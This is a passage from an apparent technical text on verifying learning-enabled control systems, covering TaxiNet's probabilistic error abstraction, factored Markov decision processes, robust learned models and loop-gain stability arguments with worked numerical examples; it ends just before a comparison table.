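The union bound uses one failure probability per component for a whole run. This does not suit TaxiNet's errors well, because a wrong estimate is often harmless and its effect depends on where the aircraft is. Watson and colleagues use a more precise method. They build a probabilistic abstraction, which is a table of the measured distribution of the network's outputs for each true state.

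1. Divide the aircraft's position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into three. This gives 15 states, plus an error state.
2. Run the network on labelled images and let C(s, y) be the number of images from state s for which it gave the estimate y. This table of counts is called a confusion matrix.
3. Divide each count by the total for its row. The result, α(y | s), is the estimated probability of the output y in state s.
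4. For each pair of states s and s′, add up α(y | s) over all the estimates y that make the controller steer the aircraft from s to s′. The sum is P(s, s′), the transition probability of a Markov chain.

The size of the chain depends only on the number of states, so the method works for a network of any size. It also needs no model of the camera.

Because TaxiNet estimates heading much less accurately in the dark, Watson and colleagues made separate tables for bright and dark images. The dark errors are also lopsided. Of the dark images taken from the centreline with the aircraft pointing straight ahead, the network classified 621 as pointing left and 499 correctly. An aircraft in the dark therefore tends to get the same wrong command repeatedly.

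#### Summaries of scenarios

A scenario is a lighting condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. Its summary is a pair (A, b). For each starting state, b gives the probability of reaching the error state during the scenario, and A gives the probabilities of ending it safely in each of the other states. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂),

because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it, ends in some state, and fails from there in the second.

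If the number of scenarios is not known in advance, a repetition rule gives a bound. Let φ be a condition on the probabilities of the starting states. Suppose that whenever φ holds, the scenario fails with probability at most ε, and φ holds again for the aircraft that survive. Then k repetitions fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

Each factor 1 − ε is a lower bound on the probability of surviving one more scenario, given survival so far, so multiplying the factors does not assume independence.

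The paper illustrates the rule with two states and the summary

A = [0.6 0.2; 0.2 0.7], b = [0.2; 0.1].

From state 1, for example, the system ends in state 1 with probability 0.6, in state 2 with probability 0.2, and in error with probability 0.2. Let φ be the condition that neither state has a starting probability above 0.7. The worst start is then 0.7 for state 1 and 0.3 for state 2, which gives a failure probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. This exceeds the paper's bound of 0.15. The system survives in state 1 with probability 0.48 and in state 2 with probability 0.35. Dividing these by their sum, 0.83, gives 0.58 and 0.42, so φ still holds. The opposite extreme, a start of 0.3 and 0.7, leads to 0.37 and 0.63, which also satisfies φ.

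With ε = 0.17, the rule gives a bound of 0.311 for two repetitions and 0.845 for ten. The exact values, calculated from the matrices for the worst starting state, are 0.301 and 0.802. The bound is slightly too high because the rule uses the worst-case failure probability for every repetition, although runs that have not yet failed have become more likely to be in the safer state.

#### What the lighting does to TaxiNet

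The table gives the probability that the aircraft leaves the permitted range of position or heading within 40 steps. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, with probability at least 0.9, and otherwise starts in the worst possible state.

| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
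| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | 0.307 |

In bright light, most of the 0.030 error probability comes from bad starts. An aircraft that is certain to start on the centreline and pointing straight has an error probability of only 0.009.

The pooled figure comes from a single table for all the images, which is equivalent to choosing the lighting at random at every step, in proportion to the numbers of bright and dark images. In practice, darkness persists from step to step, and an aircraft that taxis through 40 dark steps fails nearly twice as often as the pooled figure suggests. Both calculations use the same network and images, but the pooled one leaves out persistent lighting as a common cause of successive errors.

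If the order of bright and dark scenarios is unknown, the repetition rule still applies but gives a weak bound. Watson and colleagues found a condition φ that works for any order with ε = 0.306. After five scenarios, or 100 steps, the bound on the probability of failure is 0.84. For bright scenarios alone, they could use ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.049 after 100 steps.

Their second case study, a simulated model racing car, shows why one failure rate per scenario is not enough. Four left turns in a row fail with probability 0.338. A right turn and two straights followed by a single left turn fail with probability 0.514, but the same sequence ending in a right turn fails with probability only 0.060. The left turn's probability of failure evidently depends on the car's position and heading after the previous segments. The matrix A carries this information from one segment to the next.

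### Errors that last for several frames

In the Markov chain, the network's next error depends on the aircraft's state and the lighting, but not on whether the last estimate was wrong. Successive frames from a real camera are nearly identical, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. Suppose the network is wrong on 10% of images in some state, and three wrong estimates in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the network misreads all three frames in a given run with probability 0.001. If a patch of glare causes the errors and stays in view for all three frames, the probability could be as high as 0.1.

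Separate tables for bright and dark images remove one such cause. Wet tarmac, skid marks and a smear on the lens remain, and each can last much longer than a frame. Dividing positions into bands creates another cause. An aircraft on the centreline and one 1.5 metres to the side are in the same state, but the network may do much worse on images from one of these positions, and the aircraft may stay there for several frames.

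Watson and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they assume the lighting condition and the discrete state alone determine the distribution of estimates. They also advise readers to take the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified. An engineer could test the assumption on recorded sequences of images by comparing the error rate after a wrong estimate with the rate after a correct one. The images need to stay in order, because shuffling them would hide any dependence between consecutive errors. If the rates differ, the engineer can add "the last estimate was wrong" to the state, but this doubles the number of states in the chain and requires more data.

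The other premise is that the test images resemble those the aircraft will see in operation. In her talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu noted that these tables lack statistical guarantees and showed how to replace each probability with a confidence interval. The intervals account for the limited number of test images, but not for the possibility that they are unrepresentative. Asked about unrepresentative data, she replied that a system should be safe at least in the average case. She also suggested leaving the network's error rates as unknowns in the model and determining them through the analysis of the loop.

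### When one component changes the inputs of another

A representative set of images can stop being representative when engineers change another component. Suppose TaxiNet is wrong on 1% of images near the centreline and 20% near the edge. If the controller keeps the aircraft near the centreline 95% of the time, TaxiNet is wrong on about 2% of images overall. If a new controller takes wider turns and keeps the aircraft there only 70% of the time, the error rate rises to 6.7%, because the same network now receives more images from near the edge. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a component's strong benchmark scores do not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly, and they list the composition of evidence among the open research problems.

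One of the main reasons to verify in parts is to limit rework after a change. Vin and colleagues argue that engineers then need to re-test or re-verify only the components that changed. Their theory supports this for proofs, which cover every possible run. But a test result in their theory is a bound on the probability that a contract holds over the runs of the whole system, and the rule for combining two contracts requires both bounds to refer to the same distribution of runs. If a new controller changes that distribution, engineers can no longer use an old test of the perception system in the rule, even though that system has not changed.

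Some of the evidence in the braking study would still hold with a new controller. The sensor guarantees depend on the weather and the width of the car in front, both of which the simulator fixes at the start of each run, so the argument about the median would still cover 35% of scenes. The engineers would have to repeat the tests for the other 65% and check whether the 99% figure for the brakes still holds for the new pattern of braking.

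They could reuse the old tests if they knew how much the distribution had changed. If no run is more than r times as likely with the new controller as with the old one, the failure probability is at most r times as high. With r = 2, a bound of 4.4% becomes 8.8%. But r can grow quickly with the length of a run. If the new controller makes some outcome 5% more likely at each step, r can reach 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, after 100 steps. If the new controller can produce a run that the old one could not, no value of r is large enough.

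The probabilistic abstraction is easier to reuse because it records the error rate in each state, not how often the aircraft visits that state. In the example above, the rates of 1% and 20% are the same for both controllers, so the engineer can keep the table, insert the new controller and recalculate the Markov chain. This still requires that the state and the lighting determine the error rate, and that the table's rates are estimated from enough images of every state the new controller reaches. If the old controller never took the aircraft near the edge and all the images came from its runs, the table has no data for states near the edge.

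## Factored Markov decision processes and the growth of model error

The table of TaxiNet's errors has one row for each of 15 states, so about 11,000 labelled images were enough to fill it. An engineer could build a table of the dynamics in the same way, by counting the transitions between states. For a car in traffic, that table would need a row for every combination of positions and speeds, far too many to fill from data. A factored Markov decision process replaces the large table with a small one for each variable. An engineer can learn and check each small table as a separate component.

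### Parent sets

The state is a list of variables, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The parent set of a variable, written paᵢ, contains the variables on which its next value depends. If x[paᵢ] stands for the parents' present values and a for the action, the probability of the next state x′ is

P(x′ | x, a) = P₁(x′₁ | x[pa₁], a) × … × Pₙ(x′ₙ | x[paₙ], a).

The parent set is the component's interface. The product means that the variables' next values are independent given the current state and action.

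*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011, first published in 2003) illustrates this with computers connected in a ring. Each machine has two parents, itself and the machine before it. An administrator can reboot one machine per step and earns a reward for every machine that works. A rebooted machine always works at the next step. The others work at the next step with the following probabilities.

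| | Neighbour working | Neighbour failed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine working | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Machine failed | 0.0475 | 0.0238 |

If all four machines in a small ring are working and the administrator does nothing, all four still work one step later with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

With ten binary variables that have three parents each, a factored model needs one probability per variable for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of parent values, or 80 per action. An unfactored table needs 1,023 probabilities for each of 1,024 states, or 1,047,552 per action. If each variable could depend on all ten but the next values were still independent given the current state, the count would be 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. So independence reduces the table about a hundredfold, and small parent sets reduce it another 128-fold.

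Factoring also reduces the data needed, because every observed transition adds one sample to each variable's table. If all combinations are equally common, about 800 transitions per action give each row of the small tables 100 samples on average. The unfactored table would need 102,400 transitions per action to reach the same average.

A fixed parent set can be larger than necessary. Guestrin and colleagues describe a factory cell that anodises parts and may receive them from any other cell, but when the order is for cylindrical parts, only the cells with a lathe matter. Similarly, any two cars in traffic might collide, but at any moment a car's next movement depends directly on only a few nearby cars. A model can keep its tables small by letting the relevant parents change with the situation.

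### How local errors add up

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose the learned table for variable i is within distance εᵢ of the truth. Take two variables with true distributions P and Q and learned distributions P′ and Q′.

Replacing P with P′ and then Q with Q′ turns the true joint distribution into the learned one. The first replacement changes the probability of any joint event by at most the distance between P and P′, because the second variable still follows Q independently of the first. The second replacement adds at most the distance between Q and Q′. The distance between the two products is therefore at most the sum of these two distances. The same argument extends to more variables by replacing one factor at a time. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer,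 Abate and Parker, 2025) proves a more general version in much the same way.

For example, suppose two machines each work at the next step with probability 0.90, but the learned tables give 0.89, an error of 0.01 in each table. The model then gives a probability of 0.792 that both work, while the true probability is 0.81. The distance between the joint distributions is 0.018, slightly less than the bound of 0.02.

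We can extend the bound over time by comparing a run of the real system with a run of the model, where both start in the same state, use the same controller, and have their random draws matched as closely as possible. While the two are in the same state, the probability that they separate at the next step is at most ε = ε₁ + … + εₙ, so the probability that they separate within H steps is at most Hε. The model's error in the probability of any event during those steps, such as a crash, is therefore also at most Hε.

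With ten factors and an error of 0.001 in each, the bound is 0.01 per step and 0.5 over 50 steps. If the model predicts a 2% chance of a crash within 50 steps, the true chance could be as high as 52%. At 100 steps the bound reaches 1 and gives no information. Multiplying the probabilities that the model and the true system stay together, instead of adding the probabilities that they separate, gives a somewhat better bound of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39 over 50 steps and 0.63 over 100.

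Without further assumptions, no error bound below 0.39 is possible. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each of which breaks permanently with probability 0.001 per step, and the training data happen to contain no breakages. The learned model then predicts that nothing ever breaks, but after 50 steps the real machine has a broken part with probability 0.39. Such data are not very unusual, since about one part in twenty would last 3,000 steps without breaking.

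It takes a great deal of data to make the errors small enough. By the two-sided version of the sampling formula from the landing study, a row of a binary variable's table needs n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples to be within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ. For all 80 rows to be within 0.001 with 99.9% confidence, each row needs about 6 million samples. Reducing the 50-step bound from 0.5 to 0.01 would require an error of 0.00002 per factor and about 15 billion samples per row. (Exact intervals need fewer samples when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.)

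#### What the bound assumes

Summing the local errors is valid only if the factorisation is correct. Suppose two machines share a power supply, which fails on 1% of steps and takes both machines down. If each machine's table gives its failure probability as exactly 1%, both local errors are zero. But the model multiplies the two probabilities and predicts that both machines fail together with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The joint distributions are 0.02 apart even though the local errors add up to zero. The engineer can correct this by adding the power supply to the model and making its new state a parent of both machines' new states within the same step.

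A missing parent causes a different error. Suppose a machine works exactly when its neighbour worked one step earlier, the neighbour works 90% of the time, and the model leaves the neighbour out. The learned table gives the machine a 0.9 probability of working in every state, which matches how often it works overall. When the neighbour is down, the true probability is 0, so the error is 0.9. More data would not reduce this error and would make the engineer more confident in the 0.9 estimate.

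The local bounds must also hold in the states that the system visits, although the side-by-side argument only requires the error at each step to be small on average over the states that the real system reaches under the given controller. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) measures a model's error with an average of this kind. Like TaxiNet's overall error rate, this average changes with the controller. This is a particular problem when a planner chooses the actions, because a search for the best predicted outcome tends to favour states where the model's errors make the outcome look better than it is.

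### Factored models without factored values

The value of a state is the expected total reward from that state onwards, usually with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. A failure probability is also a value, with a reward of 1 for entering the error state and no discount. Guestrin and colleagues, citing a 1999 paper by Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr, warn that even when a trivial factored model splits into small transition tables, its values are not guaranteed to split in the same way.

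An example with two machines shows why. Machine 1 never changes its state. Machine 2 works at the next step only if both machines work now. The reward is 1 for each step on which machine 2 works, and γ is 0.9. The values are as follows.

| | Machine 2 working | Machine 2 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 working | 10 | 0 |
| Machine 1 failed | 1 | 0 |

A working machine 1 adds 9 to the value in one column and nothing in the other, so the value cannot be a sum of one term for each machine. In a longer chain, influence spreads by one link per step, so after nine steps the state of any machine in a ring of ten can depend on the starting states of all ten. Values depend on rewards many steps ahead, so they can involve all the variables at once.

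The best policy may not split into a separate policy for each machine either. The administrator can reboot only one machine at a time, so whether to reboot machine 3 depends on the condition of all the others. Sun and colleagues cite earlier results showing that planning in factored models is NP-hard and that some factored problems have a best policy that no circuit of polynomial size can represent. An engineer with ten correct tables therefore still has to analyze the whole system to find out whether it is safe.

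Learning the tables can still be much easier than learning the values directly. Sun and colleagues construct a family of factored problems in which every variable has a single parent. On these problems, a method that learns the model needs a number of runs polynomial in the run length H, while methods that use the state only through candidate values or policies need a number that grows like 2ᴴ.

One way to make planning feasible is to approximate the value by a weighted sum of functions that each involve only a few variables. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2013; first published in 2000) showed that the resulting policy can be written as a decision list. Each entry gives an action to take if a few variables have certain values, and the first matching entry applies.

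Guestrin and colleagues choose the weights by linear programming. Written out in full, the program has a constraint for every state and action, or (m + 1)2ᵐ constraints for m machines. They avoid listing these by eliminating variables one at a time. For example, to find the largest value of f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃) + h(x₃, x₄), they can first maximize f over x₁ for each value of x₂, store the maximum as a function of x₂, and then eliminate x₂ in the same way. For a chain of 40 binary variables, this takes about 160 evaluations instead of a trillion. The reduction disappears if the variables are densely connected, because the stored functions then involve many variables. With this technique, they solved problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states.

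Let β be the largest amount by which an approximate value differs from the immediate reward plus the discounted approximate value of the next state. If the algorithm converges, its policy loses at most 2γβ/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the loss could be as much as 3.8. The algorithm can compute β once it has finished, which gives an engineer a bound on the loss. The bound is relative to the best policy in the model, so it excludes any further loss caused by errors in the model's tables.

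### Independent variables become correlated

Suppose x₁ and x₂ start as independent fair coin tosses. At each step, each variable's next value equals the current x₁ with probability 0.9 and its opposite otherwise. The two draws are independent given x₁, so the transition is a product in which each variable's parent set is {x₁}. After one step, the probability that both are 1 is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. If they were still independent, it would be 0.25. The product formula holds when x₁ is known, but when x₁ is unknown, its influence on both variables makes them correlated.

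A robot that cannot see its full state has to track a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Even in a factored model, storing a separate belief about each variable is generally not enough, because the variables can become correlated. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013; originally a 1998 conference paper) gives a small example network with few connections, whose variables all start out independent but are all correlated by the third time step. Observations speed this up, because one reading can connect variables that have no common parent. For example, suppose an alarm sounds only when at least one of two machines has failed. If it sounds, finding one machine in working order proves that the other has failed.

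Unless the system consists of completely independent parts, the exact belief soon needs a probability for almost every joint state. For ten binary variables, the transition model still has 80 numbers per action, but the belief has 1,023.

### When old errors fade

Boyen and Koller propose splitting the belief back into separate pieces after every step. In the coin example, this replaces the probability of 0.41 with 0.25. Each replacement adds an error, and over thousands of steps the errors might accumulate until the belief is useless. They prove that this does not happen if the influence of the system's past states fades fast enough.

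The mixing rate μ measures how quickly a system forgets its current state. The overlap of two next-state distributions is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and μ is the smallest overlap for any pair of current states. For example, a binary variable that flips with probability 0.1 has next-state distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so its mixing rate is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

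The distance between the true belief P and the approximate belief Q is the relative entropy, the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all states. Each transition multiplies this distance by at most 1 − μ, because at least a fraction μ of the probability ends up in the same places whatever the starting state. If each replacement adds an error of at most ε, the total is at most

ε + (1 − μ)ε + (1 − μ)²ε + … = ε/μ.

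With ε = 0.001 and μ = 0.2, the expected relative entropy is at most 0.005 however long the system runs, so the expected total variation distance is at most 0.05.

The guarantee holds only on average over the observations the system might produce, so the belief may be badly wrong for a while after an unlikely series of readings. Confirming that a replacement adds at most ε is also hard, because the definition refers to the true belief, which is unknown. Boyen and Koller give a sufficient test that compares only the approximate belief before and after the replacement.

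For large systems, the mixing rate can be tiny. For ten independent variables that each flip with probability 0.1, the rate of the whole system is at most 0.01, because a system that starts with all zeros and one that starts with all ones rarely reach the same state in one step. Boyen and Koller show that if the approximate belief is a product over the variables, the relevant rate for this system is that of a single variable, 0.2. If variables influence one another, and each has at most r parents and is a parent of at most q variables (counting itself in both cases), the rate is at least (μ/r)^q, where μ is now the lowest rate of any single variable. With μ = 0.2 and r = q = 3, the bound on the total error is about 3,400 times the error of one replacement, which is too weak to be useful. The bound is probably pessimistic for systems like the water purification plant and freeway traffic that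 Boyen and Koller modeled, where they report that calculations were orders of magnitude faster with little loss of accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the transition tables are exact and only the belief is approximate. The same sum bounds the effect of errors in the tables, measured by total variation distance. If the model is wrong by at most 0.01 per step and the whole system has a mixing rate of 0.2, the model's distribution over states is wrong by at most 0.05 at any time. The earlier bound reaches 0.5 after 50 steps.

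This helps much less with safety. A system never leaves its error state, so the distribution over next states from the error state does not overlap with the distribution from any state where failure in one step is impossible, and the mixing rate is zero. Old errors may fade from an estimate of where the aircraft is now, but they do not fade from the probability that it has left the taxiway at some point. The mixing rate is also zero for motion without randomness, if different positions lead to different next positions. Errors then shrink only if the controller corrects them, which depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one pass around the loop multiplies an error.

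### Robust models learned from data

Schnitzer and colleagues keep a separate range of possible probabilities for each factor instead of reducing the errors to a single number, and they plan for the worst case within those ranges.

1. For each variable and each combination of its parents' values, they count how often each next value occurs in the data.
2. They turn each frequency into a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough that, by the union bound, all of them contain the true probabilities with a chosen overall confidence, 99.99% in the experiments.
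3. They treat nature as an opponent that may choose any probabilities within the intervals at every step, and compute the policy with the best value against that opponent.

With 99.99% confidence, the policy does at least as well in the real system as the computed value, from every starting state. This holds for any number of samples, but with few samples the intervals are wide and the guaranteed value is low.

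Step 3 is difficult because the opponent chooses a probability for each factor, but the value depends on the products of these probabilities. Suppose one variable is 1 with probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and another is 1 with probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. A simple approach bounds each joint probability separately, which puts pq between 0.02 and 0.18 and p(1 − q) between 0.14 and 0.54. The opponent may then choose pq = 0.18 and p(1 − q) = 0.14 together. But pq can be 0.18 only if p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, and then p(1 − q) is 0.42. This is another case of dependency loss, and it makes the guarantee too pessimistic.

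Schnitzer and colleagues recover most of the lost relation between each product and its factors with linear constraints called McCormick inequalities. For example, p ≥ 0.2 and q ≥ 0.1, so (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) ≥ 0, which gives pq ≥ 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02. Four such inequalities for each product rule out the impossible choice above and leave a linear program.

They first tested the method on seven known models with 100 to 262,144 states, allowing each probability to vary by 0.025. The McCormick method matched the exact worst case in all seven, to the published precision. Separate bounds gave values 8% to 36% worse. In a model of two aircraft on a collision course, the McCormick method guaranteed a 0.73 probability of passing safely, and separate bounds guaranteed 0.65. The McCormick calculation took 44 seconds, and the exact one took 42 minutes.

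In the second set of experiments, the methods had to learn the probabilities from simulated runs. The table shows how many runs each method needed to reach the guarantee that an unfactored model gave after a million runs.

| Problem | Sum of local errors | Separate bounds | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision | 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Frozen lake | 120,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
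| Stock trading | 550,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| Computer network | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |
| Two drones | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 |

The first column of results uses the sum rule, which adds up the errors of the factors. On the computer network, this rule needed 58 times as many runs as the McCormick method, partly because it was used with looser confidence bounds. The paper says that interval-based methods consistently beat the sum rule, but on the drone problem separate bounds needed more than twice as many runs as the sum rule.

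The targets in this comparison were sometimes low. For the drones, the guarantee to be matched was a 7% chance of a safe delivery. Four of the five learning problems have only two factors, so they are weak evidence about systems with dozens. The planning step computes a value for every joint state, and for ten binary variables, the linear program for a single state and action can contain nearly 37,000 McCormick inequalities. The method therefore reduces the data needed much more than the computation. It also requires the engineer to supply the correct parent sets, because with the wrong ones, more data narrows the interval around the wrong average.

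### When the factors are neural networks

The confidence interval for a row of a table is calculated from repeated visits to the same parent values. A neural network that predicts a car's next speed from continuous distances and speeds will almost never receive the same input twice, so there are no counts for calculating an interval. An engineer can measure the network's average error on test data, but that average may hide large errors in rare states.

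Even the average is hard to interpret if the dynamics are random. The usual score for networks that predict probabilities is log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. A network that always gives a yes-or-no event probability 0.5 scores 0.69 whether the event is a fair coin toss or is fully determined by the inputs. Its total variation error is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

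Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, prove a guarantee for general classes of models, not only tables. Their algorithm finds all the models in the class that fit a fixed data set well enough, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. With enough data, this policy is nearly as good as any policy whose states and actions the data cover. Coverage depends on how many times more often a state and action occur under a policy than in the data. For factored models, this ratio can be measured one factor at a time. Suppose the data are spread evenly over the 1,024 states of ten binary variables, and a policy stays in one of them. That state occurs 1,024 times as often under the policy as in the data, but if each factor has three parents, the relevant combination of parent values occurs only 8 times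 as often.

The theorem assumes that the true dynamics belong to the class of models. This is automatically true for a table with the correct parent sets, but nobody can check it for a neural network of a given size. Finding every model that fits the data is also impractical for networks, since training normally produces only one.

If engineers choose the variables, they can easily enforce the parent sets by training a separate network for each variable and giving it only that variable's parents as inputs. In a world model whose encoder computes the variables from images, the product formula may not hold, because glare in the next camera image can disturb several of the encoder's outputs at once. Those outputs then have a common cause within the step, like the two machines with one power supply, and the joint prediction can be wrong even if each network predicts its own variable perfectly.

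Small parent sets make it easier to check a network across its whole input range, at least for motion without randomness. If an engineer can bound how quickly the network's output and the true motion change with their inputs, an error measured at one point limits the error nearby, so testing a grid of points covers the whole range. With ten grid values per input, a factor with three parents needs 1,000 test points, while one network with ten inputs needs 10 billion. A network verifier can provide the bound for the network, but the engineer has to derive the bound for the true motion from physics or assume it.

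## Feedback loops and bounds on how errors are amplified

A bound on one component's error covers a single pass through that component. In a closed loop, the error also affects later inputs, because a wrong estimate changes where the next image is taken. Whether errors settle or grow depends on how strongly each component passes on the errors it receives. A contract can limit this with two numbers, g and c, by guaranteeing that if the input error is at most d, the output error is at most g × d + c. The gain g bounds how much the component amplifies input error, and c bounds the output error when the input is perfect.

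### Two contracts in a loop

Suppose e₁ is the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline during a run, and e₂ is the greatest error in the network's estimate, both in metres. The contract for the controller and the motion is e₁ ≤ 0.5e₂ + 0.1, where the 0.1 allows for wind. The contract for the camera and the network is e₂ ≤ 0.8e₁ + 0.1, because the network is less accurate away from the line. Substituting the second into the first gives

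e₁ ≤ 0.5(0.8e₁ + 0.1) + 0.1 = 0.4e₁ + 0.15,

so e₁ ≤ 0.25, and the second contract then gives e₂ ≤ 0.3. The loop gain is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

If the network's gain is 2.2 instead of 0.8, the loop gain is 1.1 and the same substitution gives e₁ ≤ 1.1e₁ + 0.15. Every positive number satisfies this, so the two contracts give no bound, though each still holds. The aircraft may stay close to the line, but these contracts are not enough to prove it. The bounds are already weak when the loop gain is just below 1. A network gain of 1.9, for example, gives a loop gain of 0.95 and bounds of 3 metres for e₁ and 5.8 for e₂.

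The algebra has a gap, because subtracting 0.4e₁ from both sides is valid only if e₁ is finite. An error that grew for ever would satisfy both contracts. This is the same circularity seen earlier in assume-guarantee reasoning, and it can again be repaired with a delay and a safe start. Suppose each contract bounds one error at each step in terms of the other error at the previous step. If the run starts with e₁ ≤ 0.25 and e₂ ≤ 0.3, the next bounds are 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.25 and 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the same bounds hold at every later step. If both errors start at 1 metre, the bounds fall to 0.55 and 0.58 after two steps and keep approaching 0.25 and 0.3.

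With the gain of 2.2, the same calculation still gives a bound for a limited time. From a start of 1 metre, it guarantees that the aircraft stays within the 8-metre limit for 29 steps, but not for 30.

### Input-to-state stability

A system is input-to-state stable if its distance from the target state never exceeds the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting distance and fades to zero with time. The second depends only on the largest disturbance. For example, if the aircraft halves its cross-track error at every step and the wind pushes it by at most 0.1 metres per step, then

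|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ |x(0)| + 0.2.

An aircraft that starts with a position error of 4 metres has an error of at most 0.33 metres after five steps. This is a gain contract that allows for the initial error and treats the other components' errors as disturbances.

Engineers usually prove input-to-state stability with a Lyapunov function, a non-negative function V that is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it. In a network of components, each has its own function Vᵢ. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, require that at every step

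Vᵢ(next) ≤ γᵢ₁V₁ + … + γᵢₙVₙ + ψ|dᵢ|,

where γᵢⱼ is the gain from component j to component i, and ψ is the gain from the outside disturbance dᵢ. Their small-gain condition is that for every component i, the gains γᵢⱼ add up to at most 1 − ε, for some ε above zero.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let V be the largest of the Vᵢ at each moment, and let d bound the size of every disturbance. Every Vⱼ is at most V, so V(k+1) ≤ (1 − ε)V(k) + ψd. Repeating this step gives

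V(k) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵏ V(0) + ψd/ε.

This bound does not depend on the number of components, so it is the same for ten cars as for a thousand. The union bound on failure probabilities, however, weakens with each component added.

The condition can fail just because of the units chosen. For example, gains of 0.5 and 1.6 fail it because the second exceeds 1, even though the loop gain is 0.8. If the engineer measures e₂ in units of 1.8 metres, the gains become 0.9 and 0.89, and the condition holds. Changing units cannot fix gains of 0.5 and 2.2, because their product is 1.1 in any units.

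### Where gains come from, and why they are often too large

A function has the Lipschitz bound L if changing its input by d changes its output by at most L × d. Such a bound is a gain contract. In TaxiNet's steering rule, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, the gains are 0.74 for p and 0.44 for θ, so errors of up to 0.5 in p and 2 in θ change φ by at most 0.37 + 0.88 = 1.25. For a neural network, the simplest way to get a bound is to multiply the largest gains of its layers, which is valid but often very loose. Ten layers with a gain of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, although the change that one layer amplifies most may barely affect the next layer's output.

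Using a single gain for each component can also make it impossible to prove that a stable loop is stable. Suppose the network multiplies position errors by 0.1 and heading errors by 2.2, while the controller and the motion together multiply position errors by 0.5 and heading errors by 0.1. Each pass around the loop then multiplies position errors by 0.05 and heading errors by 0.22, so both die out. But a single gain must cover the worst case, so it is 2.2 for the network and 0.5 for the controller and motion. Their product is a loop gain of 1.1, and a proof that errors shrink needs a gain below 1.

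Subtraction adds to the problem. In the interval analysis of a cut loop, for example, using separate bounds gave a gain of 1.5 when the true gain was 0.5.

Measuring errors differently can remove some of this looseness. In the position and heading example, suppose we weight a heading error in the estimate a fifth as much as the same heading error in the aircraft. The network's gain is then 0.44, the other gain stays at 0.5, and the loop gain is 0.22, which is the true value. A Lyapunov function is in effect a choice of how to measure errors, which is one reason to train a neural network to find a good one.

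Gains also matter for a world model that predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes the next input. Suppose the model adds an error of at most 0.01 per step. With a gain of 0.9, the total error never exceeds 0.1, but with a gain of 1.1 the bound is 11.6 after 50 steps.

### Robustness contracts for learned controllers

A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) has no formula that gives its gains. *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2024) outlines a method for verifying a closed loop that contains such a controller and a perception system that makes errors, building on work that Naik and Nuzzo presented in 2020. A robustness contract requires that the controller's outputs for any two inputs within δ of each other be within some ε of each other. When the two inputs are the true state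 and the perception system's estimate of it, the contract bounds how far a perception error of up to δ can move the command.

This requirement is weak on its own, because a controller that always steers hard left meets it. The method therefore also requires a proof that the loop is input-to-state stable, with the change in the command treated as the disturbance. Together, the two requirements bound how far the system can stray.

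The engineer still has to show that the perception error stays below δ. If that error grows as the aircraft moves away from the centreline, δ depends on the distance that the method is supposed to bound. The engineer then also needs a perception contract and has to check the loop gain, as in the first example.

### Training certificates in parts

Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, trained a controller and a Lyapunov function V together for each component of a network. Under their slightly different rule, a component's V must be falling at a set rate whenever it is at least as large as a slightly reduced value of each neighbour's V. The component with the largest V always meets this condition, so the largest V in the network is always falling.

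Each Lyapunov function combines a quadratic term with small neural networks that have two hidden layers of 64 units. By construction, the function is never negative and the gains between neighbours are below 1. Training draws random states and penalises violations of the rule. Because the rule is an "if … then" statement, which is awkward to train on, the loss is a weighted sum of two penalties, one for meeting the condition and one for a Lyapunov function that falls too slowly. Some component always meets the condition, so this sum can never reach zero, and a low training loss therefore does not show that the rule holds.

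The table compares the method with two others that train one controller and one Lyapunov function for the whole system. The figures are average rewards in simulation, and higher is better.
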